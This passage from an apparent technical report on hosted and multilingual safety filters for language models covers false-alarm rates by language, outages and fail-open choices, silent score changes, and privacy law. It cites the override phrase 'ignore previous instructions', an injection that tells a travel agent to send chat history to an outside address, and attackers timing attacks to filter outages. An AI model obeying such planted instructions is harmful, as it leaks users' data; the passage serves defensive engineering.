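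These tests give little information about false alarms. Four of the six datasets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. A fifth, JBB-Behaviors, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. An operator would have to measure false alarms separately before using the filter in Thai.

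### Generating examples from a written policy

HaloGuard's developers generated training data from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories, following the approach of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that share the topic and vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. For example, the harmless counterpart to a request about arson might be a question about how investigators detect accelerants.

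Other language models then translate the pairs into 46 languages besides English. For an early version, the developers had only the harmful prompts translated, and the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of attack. It flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, so the developers began translating both sides of each pair.

Automatic checks remove refusals, as well as translations that repeat the same words over and over. Such repetition affected more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output. For harmful prompts, another language model also checks that the translation has kept the original intent. In an Amharic trial, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Sangfor's update system failed on a low-resource language for a similar reason.

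*HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates by language group for two sizes of the filter.

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8 billion parameters | Missed harm, 0.8 billion | False alarms, 4 billion | Missed harm, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
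| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The filter misses few harmful prompts in any group, but in the last two it flags more than half of the harmless ones. The developers describe the table as an internal evaluation, but its overall averages match those for PolyGuardPrompts, and the group figures produce those averages if the groups contain that benchmark's 17 languages. If so, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai. The table has no row for African languages, although the training data includes seven.

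The developers attribute the false alarms in these two groups partly to a shortage of harmful examples in the training data, but their figures don't support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the filter does much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a filter less likely to flag text. The cause is unclear, and the larger model reduced the problem only slightly.

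### Making data for one language

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a 0.6-billion-parameter filter designed mainly for Russian. Its training data consists of 464,092 texts, 60% in Russian and the rest in English, and includes Russian instruction datasets, translated safety data and synthetic attacks. Where possible, each harmful text is paired with a harmless one on a related subject. For example, fascist propaganda is paired with a text on the history of fascism.

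The developers also altered the spelling or formatting of some texts, for example by writing Russian in Latin letters. They altered harmless texts as well as attacks, so that the filter wouldn't treat unusual spelling as a sign of attack. Ordinary users also write in Latin letters or forget to switch keyboards, and if only the attacks were altered in training, the filter would tend to block their messages. In a toy filter whose only feature is altered spelling, that feature would get a large weight if every altered training text were an attack, and zero weight if attacks were equally common among altered and unaltered texts.

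The table shows error rates for Russian requests in their original form and after alteration, along with each filter's median time per check.

| Filter | Original: false alarms | Original: missed | Altered: false alarms | Altered: missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% | 153 ms |
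| Llama Guard 3-8B | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% | 63 ms |

Specialising in Russian gave this small filter an advantage over a general multilingual filter of the same size. It was faster than the much larger Qwen3Guard and missed slightly fewer altered attacks, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms on altered text. Oblakov and colleagues tried six further rounds of training data and one change of training method, but these repeatedly reduced one kind of error on altered text only by increasing the other.

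The comparison favours HiveTraceGuard-Pro because its developers wrote the test and used it during development. The filter also caught 99.9% of the 4,417 Russian attacks mentioned earlier, but at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with its training data. It caught 91% of 156 Russian attacks that the developers had set aside until the filter was final.

Training took only about 5.5 hours on one graphics processor, so most of the work is probably collecting and checking the data. A developer has to repeat that work for every language. The filter was also weaker in English, where it missed 20.6% of the harmful requests in one public test.

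### Translated tests and native speakers

A test translated from English can show whether a filter recognizes familiar harms in another language, but not whether it covers harms missing from the English dataset. Bansal and Mishra also tested their CREST models on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions about cultural sensitivities in particular regions. They counted every question as harmful, so the detection rate can be calculated from F1. The larger model detected only about 40% of the questions and the smaller one 53%, although both had average F1 scores above 80 on the English versions of the six safety datasets. Some of these questions may fall outside what the models were trained to block, but nothing in the translated test results indicated that detection would be this low.

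Translation can make a filter's score too low or too high. If the translation softens a harmful prompt, the filter may correctly pass it and still be marked wrong. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training and the test data, so CREST may have scored higher by learning patterns in machine-translated text that real users' prompts don't share. Zhang and colleagues doubt that translation explains their results for main models, since 22 configurations were least safe in English. They accept that only a test with matching content, written by native speakers in each language, would fully settle the question.

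*MrGuard* (2025) measures how often a filter gives the same verdict to a prompt and its translation. An operator can use this rate to find languages the filter handles poorly, without labeling any prompts. But a filter that passes every prompt would also score perfectly, and the score depends on the translation.

Native speakers can check whether a translation has kept the original text's meaning and label. Kumar and colleagues had 50 items checked in each of 16 languages, with three reviewers per item. The reviewers gave the translations an average quality score of 81 out of 100. The researchers measured agreement about harm with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Translation rarely changed the majority verdict, with an alpha of 0.94 between the English texts and their translations. But the reviewers often disagreed with one another about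 what counted as harmful, with an alpha of only 0.46.

Fifty items are too few to find rare errors. If 1% of the translations in a language reversed the meaning, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

Reviewing translations also can't add harms that were missing from the dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of main models, partly addresses this with templates that have blanks for local groups, institutions and events. An ordinary translation keeps the names from the English original. Filling in the blanks still requires someone who knows which local names and situations matter.

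Native speakers can write such prompts, as the experts in six African countries did for *UbuntuGuard*. They would also need to include harmless prompts in everyday slang and mixed languages, so that the operator can measure false alarms. With 200 harmful prompts, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a large gap from the detection rate in English, but not to choose between two filters whose rates differ by a few points.

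## What a hosted filter does to availability

The Amazon, Microsoft and Google filters with published language lists are all hosted. An operator who uses one gets wide language coverage without training a filter, but the application can't safely answer users until the other company's service returns a result.

### Waiting for the verdict

Suppose a prompt takes 40 milliseconds to reach the hosted filter, the filter takes 60 to score it, and the verdict takes 40 to come back. If the main model waits for the verdict, it starts 140 milliseconds late. An operator can hide this delay by starting the main model at once and holding back its answer until the verdict arrives. The operator then pays for answers to prompts that the filter blocks, and an agent still has to wait for the verdict before calling any tools.

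A person chatting won't notice a 140-millisecond check, but an agent waits for another one after every tool output. Liu counted 3.5 tool outputs per task in AgentDojo. With the user's prompt, that makes 4.5 checks, which add about 0.6 seconds to each task.

Agents also reach rate limits sooner. If users start three tasks a second and each task needs an average of 4.5 checks, the application needs 13.5 checks a second. A provider that accepts only 10 a second will reject some of them, even when its service is working normally.

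The developer also has to choose how long the application waits for a slow reply. Suppose 99% of checks finish within 0.3 seconds and the slowest take 5 seconds. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, 1% of checks fail at the first attempt. If the application retries once and the two attempts are independent, 0.01% fail twice, and nobody waits much more than 0.6 seconds.

During an overload, the attempts aren't independent. Nearly every first attempt may time out, and the retries then double the traffic to a service that already can't keep up. Operators can limit the damage by allowing only one or two retries, waiting a random interval before each, and briefly pausing all calls to the filter after a run of failures.

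### Failing open and failing closed

When the last attempt to call the filter fails, the application must decide what to do with the unchecked text. It can fail open, passing the text to the main model, which keeps the service running but also lets attacks through. Or it can fail closed, blocking the text, which keeps unchecked text from the model but cuts users off from the service. Losing the service can also be a serious harm, for example when someone is using a medical helpline or an agent is halfway through a booking.

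Operators may not know whether their system blocks or allows requests when a hosted filter doesn't answer. AISIX is a gateway, a program that sits between applications and language models and can call hosted filters from several companies. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway's documentation, AISIX now fails closed by default, which means it rejects a request with an error code if a filter doesn't answer. Before version 0.11.0, it let such requests through unscanned by default. Operators who hadn't set this option in their configuration file therefore got the opposite behaviour after upgrading.

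The gateway has separate settings for prompts and answers. It also has a monitor mode, in which filters record what they would have blocked without blocking it. If a hosted filter is unreachable in that mode, the request goes ahead.

When the gateway fails open, it records the reason with the request, such as a timeout at a particular filter. The operator can use these records to find the unchecked texts and scan them once the filter is back. A late scan may reveal an attack in time to cancel a payment or suspend an account, though it can't undo an answer the model has already given.

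When API7's gateway fails closed, one of its metrics labels the request "blocked", as it would an attack. API7 tells operators to check a second label, the error type, to distinguish the two. An operator who watches only the first label could mistake an outage for a wave of attacks.

Failing closed also protects only the text that the application sends to the filter. AISIX never checks uploaded files, whatever the setting, and its records don't show that the files were skipped.

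### When both services have to work

If an application fails closed, it works only when both the main model and the filter do. For two services that fail independently, the combined availability is

A = A₁ × A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the shares of time that each one works. With a main model at 99.9% and a filter at 99.5%, A is about 99.4%. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the application is down for 4.3 hours, compared with 0.7 for the main model alone.

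Failing open turns most of those lost hours into unfiltered ones:

| When the filter is down | Hours without service | Hours without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 4.3 | 0 |
| Fail open | 0.7 | 3.6 |

The harm from the 3.6 unfiltered hours depends on how good the filter is. Suppose attackers send 100 attacks an hour and the filter misses 10% of them. It lets through about 7,160 attacks while it is working, and the outage adds 360, or about 5% more. If the filter misses only 1%, it lets through about 720 while it is working, and the same outage adds about 50% more. An operator with a weak filter therefore gains little by failing closed, at least while attacks arrive evenly. But attackers could watch public status pages for an outage and then send far more than 100 attacks an hour. If the application can move money, a single successful attack may also be enough to cause serious harm.

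The formula treats a service as either working or not. Hosted services also fail on scattered individual requests, which matters more for agents because they can need many checks per task. If 0.5% of checks fail at random and a task needs ten of them, about 4.9% of tasks will have at least one failed check. A retry fixes nearly all of these failures but doesn't help during an hour-long outage.

### Failures that overlap

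Independence is only an assumption. Let d₁ and d₂ be the shares of time that the main model and the filter are down, and let o be the share of time that both are down together. Then

A = 1 − d₁ − d₂ + o

With the same figures as before, the application is down for 4.3 hours a month if the two services never fail together, and 3.6 hours if the main model fails only when the filter is also down. If the failures are independent, the total is close to 4.3 hours, because the two services are rarely down at the same time.

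An operator who rents the filter and the main model from one provider may lose slightly less time to outages than one who uses two providers, because the two services can fail together. This also helps an application that fails open, meaning it accepts unfiltered prompts when the filter is down, since those prompts can't reach the main model while it is down too. The advantage disappears if the operator keeps a backup model with another provider, because the backup would then have no filter.

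A shared incident can still be worse than the formula suggests when the services are only partly down. If each service independently fails on 30% of requests, only 49% get through both.

OpenAI's incident record shows both patterns. Its Moderation API is a hosted filter for harmful content, which customers can use whether or not their main model comes from OpenAI. The table lists six incidents that affected the API.

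| Date | Services affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Moderation and image generation | 48 minutes from first notice to recovery |
| 6 June 2025 | Moderation | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 1–2 November 2025 | Moderation | 36 hours 20 minutes |
| 23 April 2026 | Moderation | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 23–24 July 2026 | Moderation, language models and many others | 28 hours, with interruptions |
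| 17 September 2026 | Moderation, language models and many others | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The longest incident was the one in November. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) says it lasted from 2 a.m. Pacific time on 1 November to 1:20 p.m. the next day, about 36 hours including the extra hour when American clocks went back. If every check had failed, that would have been as much downtime as 99.5% availability allows in ten months. But OpenAI classed it as a partial outage and gave no error rate. If a fifth of checks failed, the loss was equivalent to a full outage of about 7 hours.

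In April 2026, OpenAI reported errors and slow responses and fixed them by adding capacity, so the service had probably been overloaded. The times come from *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a copy of the status updates published by the outage tracker Pingoru. In both incidents, an application that used OpenAI's filter and failed closed, meaning it blocked requests the filter couldn't check, would have turned users away even if its main model was working normally.

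By contrast, OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) reports simultaneous errors in the filter and an image generator. The two most recent incidents in the table were much broader. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) records degraded performance in the filter and both main interfaces to OpenAI's language models from 20:20 to 21:50 UTC on 17 September 2026.

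In July, OpenAI traced part of the trouble to another company. BTW Media reported that the incident affected twelve components of OpenAI's API, and that OpenAI was working on a fix with an unnamed "downstream infrastructure provider". The University of Colorado Boulder's *Service Restored* (2026) gave its staff and students the same explanation. Two hosted services with different owners can therefore fail together if both rent from the same infrastructure company, and their customers may not learn that the services share a provider until both fail.

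Studies of what causes incidents suggest that a filter and a main model hosted by the same provider should often fail together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a 2025 study of 156 severe incidents, sorts them into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A configuration error may disable only the filter, but a failed network or data centre is likely to affect both the filter and the main model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

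### What availability figures leave out

To use the formula, an operator needs an availability figure for the filter, but published figures are hard to apply. OpenAI warns that its figures are aggregated across all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's availability may differ.

Status pages can also be late. The June 2025 errors lasted from 18:50 to 20:20 UTC, but the first update in OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) is timed at 21:13. If that time is also in UTC, the notice appeared 53 minutes after the errors ended, too late for an application that waits for the status page before switching to a backup. An application should count its own failed checks instead.

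Incident durations are also unreliable. The July 2026 incident stayed open for 28 hours, but Pingoru's timeline shows OpenAI investigating or working on a fix for only about 5.6 of them. The rest was monitoring, or gaps before the errors returned. One version of the tracker's OpenAI page lists 39 hours of downtime since late January 2026, while another lists 392 hours with an open incident in June alone. Much of the June total comes from two incidents, each more than eleven days long, in a version of the service for US government customers, so most other customers would have noticed nothing.

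The broadest count is in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of outages at AI companies. It lists 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 developers of language models from January 2025 to mid-October 2026, totaling 2,586.5 hours. That averages 152 hours per company over 15,600 hours, or about 7 hours in a 30-day month. The average is rough because the companies probably differ a great deal and many disruptions affect only some requests. The count also covers whole services rather than filters specifically, and its 24-hour limit would exclude an incident as long as the Moderation API's in November 2025.

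Wu used the registry to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer traders than usual released new trading programs, apparently because they write code with AI tools. Programs already in use kept trading, since they don't call a language model for each trade. An application with a hosted filter needs the outside service for every request, so it lacks this protection.

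### Score changes under a fixed threshold

A hosted filter can be available all month and still change what it blocks, because the operator sets the threshold but the provider can replace the model that produces the scores. If the threshold is 0.5, a text that scored 0.55 under the old model and scores 0.45 under the new one will no longer be blocked.

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Websites used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to evaluate language models. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used the service in February 2023 to rescore a public dataset that it had scored before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 prompts went from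 non-toxic to toxic.

The effect was larger at a higher threshold. Of the dataset's full texts, each a prompt with its continuation, 25,000 originally scored at least 0.75. After rescoring, 5,228 were left. A site that blocked texts at that threshold would have blocked about a fifth as many of these texts as before.

Scores for an ordinary site's traffic would probably have changed less. The dataset contains, by design, equal numbers of texts from each quarter of the old scale, so it has far more high-scoring texts than normal conversation does, and those scores could fall the most. The counts don't show whether the new model was worse. Jigsaw retrained it partly to correct biases, and some of the texts that no longer counted as toxic may have been false alarms.

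Operators want providers to update their filters, since a filter that never changes will miss new attacks. But Jigsaw changed the model behind Perspective API without letting users stay on an older version. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also reports that there was no log of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users that it couldn't announce them all. Jigsaw also didn't document that the service scored only the beginning of a long text.

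An operator can detect such changes by sending the filter the same few hundred labelled texts every day. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend much the same for research benchmarks. Since the texts never change, a shift in their scores suggests that the model has changed rather than the traffic, provided that the filter normally gives the same text the same score. The operator can then use the labels to check whether the detection rate or the false-alarm rate has changed, and choose a new threshold. If the provider does offer fixed versions, the operator can stay on one and test the next before switching.

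### When the provider closes the service

Perspective API will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it wants to work on new problems. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media had built it into their comment systems. The same researchers found 241 papers that used or studied it. One reason for its popularity was that it was always free. A customer that moves to a paid service will now have to pay for every text it checks.

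Jigsaw stopped accepting new users and requests for higher rate limits in February 2026, ten months before the closing date. After that, a site whose traffic outgrew its limit had to leave some comments unchecked or find another filter early.

Small operators may have no replacement ready. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one administrator writes that the community has no other tool against toxic comments. Others suggest using a general-purpose language model, which Discourse can already use to detect spam.

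An operator that replaces Perspective with any other filter will need a new threshold, because Perspective's scores aren't calibrated and a threshold of 0.8 may be much stricter or looser on another filter. While both services are running, the operator can send them the same sample of its own traffic and choose a threshold for the new one that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. After Perspective closes, the operator can compare the two filters only on texts with saved Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published these scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which helps, but the texts may not resemble the operator's traffic.

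### Preparing for a filter outage

A second hosted filter is the most direct remedy for outages. If each filter is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.0025% of the time. With a main model that is available 99.9% of the time, the application is then down for about 0.74 hours a month, instead of 4.3 with one filter. If one in five of the first filter's outages also affects the second, downtime is about 1.4 hours. Filters that share a cloud company may fail together, so the operator should ask both providers which cloud companies they depend on, although a provider may not disclose this.

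Each filter also needs its own thresholds and tests, including tests in every language that matters to the application. The operator must pay for a second contract, and another company receives users' texts.

A simple local check can keep running when the provider is down. AISIX checks keyword lists and searches for personal data inside the gateway, without calling an outside service. A small classifier, such as the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, can also run locally. Such a fallback will usually miss more attacks than the hosted filter, but it catches some that would get through with no filter. In the earlier example, 360 attacks arrive during 3.6 hours of outage. A fallback that catches 60% of them lets 144 through, compared with 36 for a working hosted filter and all 360 with no filter. More false alarms are also easier to accept for a few hours than for a month, though using a local filter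 as a permanent replacement involves different tradeoffs.

An application can make different choices for different functions. While the filter is down, the travel-planning agent in *LlamaFirewall* could go on answering questions about a saved itinerary but stop opening review pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. It could also stop sending messages and making payments, or ask the user to confirm each one. An attack that gets past the fallback can then do much less harm, and most users can still do part of what they came for. Work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing a batch of documents overnight, can wait in a queue until the filter returns.

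The operator needs to test these arrangements before an outage. They can block the connection to the filter in a copy of the application, then send that copy harmless prompts and known attacks. This shows whether the timeout works, the fallback starts and the risky functions stop. The test is worth repeating after software upgrades, since AISIX is probably not the only product whose default has changed.

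## What a hosted filter does to privacy

The provider of a hosted filter receives a copy of what the application's users write. The operator can't send only the suspicious texts, because the filter's job is to find out which ones are suspicious. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts with 500 attacks, 99.5% of the texts that reach the provider are harmless.

### What leaves the operator's systems

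The provider often receives more than the user's prompt. Check Point's (2026) privacy data sheet for its hosted filter AI Guardrails, also known as Lakera Guard, lists prompts, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the main model), tool information, the model's answers and, if the operator enables them, uploaded files. The service also processes IP addresses, session IDs, timestamps and embeddings of the prompts. Even without the text, an IP address and timestamps can suggest who used a medical chatbot and when.

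Agents send more data to a hosted filter, because the filter also has to check tool outputs for indirect injections. These outputs may be emails, calendar entries or bank records, and they often concern people who have never used the application. If a recruiter's application uses a hosted filter to check CVs for hidden instructions, the filter's provider receives every candidate's work history and contact details.

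Some attacks are spread over several messages, so an operator may send the provider the whole conversation with every check. For a conversation with ten user messages, the provider then receives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 messages instead of 10. The repeats contain nothing new, but a provider that stores them has more copies to protect and delete. Sending only the newest message results in fewer copies, but the filter may miss an attack that is recognizable only in context.

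### A new recipient or the same one

If an operator already rents a GPT model from OpenAI, adding OpenAI's Moderation API does not send the text to another company. OpenAI may, however, handle text sent to the filter under different rules.

A filter hosted by another company adds a recipient of users' text, with its own staff, suppliers and security weaknesses. If the company running the main model and the company running the filter each have an independent 1% chance per year of exposing the text they store, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The change is greater for an operator that runs the main model on its own machines, because without the hosted filter the text would not leave those machines.

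The company that hosts a model isn't always its developer. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, hosts models from several developers. AWS promises in *Deploy generative AI with confidence* that Bedrock never uses inputs and outputs to train base models or shares them with those developers. An operator who uses Anthropic's Claude with Bedrock's own filter therefore sends the text to AWS, not to Anthropic, both to filter it and to run the model.

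A hosted filter can also reduce the personal data that the main model's provider receives. Lakera's *Data Leakage Prevention* describes how the company's filter can mask this data before a prompt goes to an outside language model. The filter's provider still receives the original prompt.

### What the filter's provider keeps

The table compares four hosted filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Model Armor, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Check Point's AI Guardrails. The terms come from OpenAI's data-control documentation, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* and Check Point's data sheet.

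| Filter | Text kept by default | Used for training | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | None | No, unless the customer opts in | No stored text to review |
| Model Armor | None | No stored text to train on | No stored text to review |
| Content Safety | None "in the model" | No | Samples that the customer volunteers |
| AI Guardrails | For the subscription and three months afterwards | Not stated | Staff whose work requires access |

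Microsoft's wording for Content Safety only rules out keeping the text in the model, so a copy could still be in a log. Microsoft also writes that the service stores and processes data to monitor for misuse. An operator who needs a guarantee that no copy exists should have it written into the contract.

Check Point keeps text for much longer than the others by default, although customers can delete prompts and restrict or turn off the storage of pseudonymised ones. Retention matters because it determines how much a single breach or court order can reach:

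texts stored = texts per day × days kept

At 100,000 texts a day, a provider with a 30-day limit stores 3 million texts at any time. If a customer deletes nothing, the provider would hold 73 million after a two-year subscription. The data sheet doesn't mention training, so the operator should also ask whether the provider trains on the texts.

The settings in AWS's *Data retention* apply to the interfaces for main models, so an operator can't assume that choosing zero retention there also covers Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails.

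### Chat models have different terms

Providers often keep less text from a moderation service than from a chat model. OpenAI keeps no text from the Moderation API, but by default its abuse-monitoring logs can hold chat prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Google's Model Armor discards text once the check is finished, whereas Gemini models keep inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

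For chat models on Azure, Microsoft runs automated checks for misuse and may store a sample of prompts and answers for its employees to read. For models in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. Approved customers can have the storage and human review turned off, but the automated checks may continue.

On Bedrock, data retention depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exception for some approved customers. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

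A hosted filter that stores no data does little for privacy if the main model's host keeps the same prompts for a month, so an operator has to check the terms of both services.

When an operator uses a rented chat model as the filter, as GuardrailAgent does when it calls an outside language model to judge prompts, the provider's chat terms apply to the filter too. The texts that such a filter needs to examine most closely are also the most likely to trigger the provider's own misuse checks, and the provider may then store them and have people review them. AWS makes an exception for gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI model that takes an operator's written policy as input, and doesn't keep its flagged traffic for such review.

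### When a court overrides the terms

OpenAI's 30-day limit applies "unless longer retention is required by law". An American court required longer retention in 2025, when *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what its models had written. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered data that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

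The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Team and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but the company still had to keep the logs already saved under the order.

The operators affected by the order weren't parties to the case and had no way to keep the 30-day limit in force. The exemption for zero retention shows that not storing text protects it better than promising to delete it later, because a company can't preserve a log it never wrote. For the same reason, an order like this would preserve much more text from a chat model that an operator uses as a filter than from a moderation service that keeps no text.

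### When a supplier has a breach

A provider's suppliers may also hold customer data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website where developers manage their API accounts. The data included:

- names and email addresses on API accounts
- approximate locations, based on the browser
- operating systems and browsers
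- referring websites
- organisation and user IDs

OpenAI reported that the attacker obtained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. The breach therefore exposed data about operators and their developers, not about the people whose prompts they sent. Zero retention of prompts wouldn't have prevented this, because the data came from the accounts. An attacker who knows which developers use a service can still send them convincing emails to steal their API keys, and OpenAI warned customers about such messages.

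### Legal duties

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the operator is usually the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the filter's provider is a processor acting for it. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them. Among other things, the processor must:

- handle the data "only on documented instructions from the controller"
- keep it secure and confidential
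- get the operator's written authorisation before using other processors
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the operator chooses
- give the operator the information it needs to check compliance

Article 28's rule on other processors applies to many hosted filters. Check Point, for example, stores data on Amazon's cloud. If a processor breaks the regulation by deciding for itself what to use the data for, Article 28 also treats it as a controller for that use. This could apply to a provider that trained its own products on customers' prompts without authorisation.

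The duty to delete has an exception for storage required by EU or member state law. The exception doesn't cover American court orders, so an American court could order a provider to keep text that its European contract requires it to delete.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. A transfer is allowed only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, the parties use safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Check Point uses standard clauses between its own companies, and its American company has also certified that it follows the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in 2023.

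In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers and most healthcare providers. Before a hospital lets an outside company "create, receive, maintain, or transmit" patient information on its behalf, the company must agree in writing to protect that information. Receiving the information is enough to require an agreement, so a hospital that uses a hosted filter to check patients' messages needs one with the filter's provider, even if the provider discards the messages immediately.

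OpenAI offers both a data-processing addendum and a HIPAA agreement. The HIPAA agreement doesn't cover everything OpenAI sells; for example, it excludes live web search. A hospital should therefore confirm that the agreement covers the moderation service as well as the chat model.

### Removing personal data before sending

Before sending text to the hosted filter, an operator can use a program on its own machines to replace personal details with labels such as "[NAME]". The main model can still receive the original text. If the hosted filter replaces the details instead, its provider has already received them.

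Redaction programs find card numbers more easily than names, because a card number has a fixed format, while a name may be misspelled, rare in the program's training data or identical to an ordinary word. Some text, such as "I'm the only midwife on the island", identifies a person without any name or number.

The list of details to remove can also be too short. In its basic mode, Model Armor's detector looks for credit card numbers, financial account numbers, two kinds of American tax or social security number, and two kinds of Google Cloud credential, so it would miss a patient's name, address and diagnosis. The advanced mode lets operators define more types. Trend Micro, a security company, warns customers that its filters remove common personal data from prompts but may miss some.

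Small miss rates add up over a conversation. If a program finds each detail with probability r, independently, the chance that it removes all k details is

P(all removed) = r^k

With r = 95%, the chance of leaking at least one detail rises from 5% for a text with one detail to 40% for a text with ten.

Under HIPAA, an organisation can treat health information as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of any way to identify the person from what remains. The list includes names, most locations smaller than a state, and all dates related to the person except the year. A chatbot user who writes that her operation was on 3 March has therefore included an identifier, even if she doesn't give her name.

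Redaction may also change what the filter detects. An attack such as "ignore previous instructions" contains no personal data, so removing names should leave it intact. But the injection in *LlamaFirewall*'s travel example tells the agent to send the chat history to an outside address. If the program replaces that address with "[EMAIL]", the filter can no longer detect that the destination is unfamiliar. A request to find out where a named person lives loses less information, because the label that replaces the name still shows that the request is about a particular person.

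The labels themselves could cause false alarms if the filter's training data contained few of them. Liu found that formatting alone can change a filter's false-alarm rate, by removing field names from tool outputs. That test didn't involve redaction, though, and labels might raise or lower the rate.

An operator can measure how redaction affects the filter by running it on the same labelled texts before and after redaction and comparing the detection and false-alarm rates. The texts should contain made-up personal details, so that the operator doesn't send real ones to the provider. They should also cover every language the application supports, because redaction programs may have the same language gaps as filters.

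### Keeping the text in one region

Processing text in one region can avoid a transfer abroad, but a provider that stores text in a region may process it elsewhere. OpenAI offers both storage and processing in the United States and Europe, and for some models in the United Arab Emirates. It offers only storage in seven other places, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. Choosing a storage region makes little difference for the Moderation API, because it doesn't store text.

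Operators can also overlook the default settings for where data is processed. Check Point's *Data Regions* explains that, by default, AI Guardrails stores logs in the EU but allows processing in the EU, the United States or Singapore. Its general web address sends each request to the closest of the three, so an operator with servers in New York could have its requests processed in the United States even though its logs are stored in the EU. To keep processing in the EU, the operator has to use the EU address. It should also forbid the other regions, so that the service rejects any request sent to them.

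Some providers offer weaker filters to customers who keep processing in certain regions. If a customer requires processing to stay in South Korea or Australia, Google Cloud offers only its sensitive-data detector, without the filter for injections and jailbreaks. In the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Singapore, it offers the injection filter without multi-language detection. It offers both in the EU and the United States. Customers elsewhere may have to choose between stricter data location and better detection.

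AWS customers face a similar choice. The Bedrock tier with the widest language coverage relies on processing in several regions, so AWS may move prompts and results out of the customer's main region, although they stay in the same larger area, such as the United States.

A hosted filter can also send text from an agent's tools somewhere the operator didn't choose. Google Cloud's *Data residency and endpoints* warns that if Model Armor isn't available in the jurisdiction where a tool runs, Google may send the tool's data to another jurisdiction for screening.

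Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data even if it stores that data in another country. This includes any text that an American company stores on its European servers.

### Contracts for zero retention

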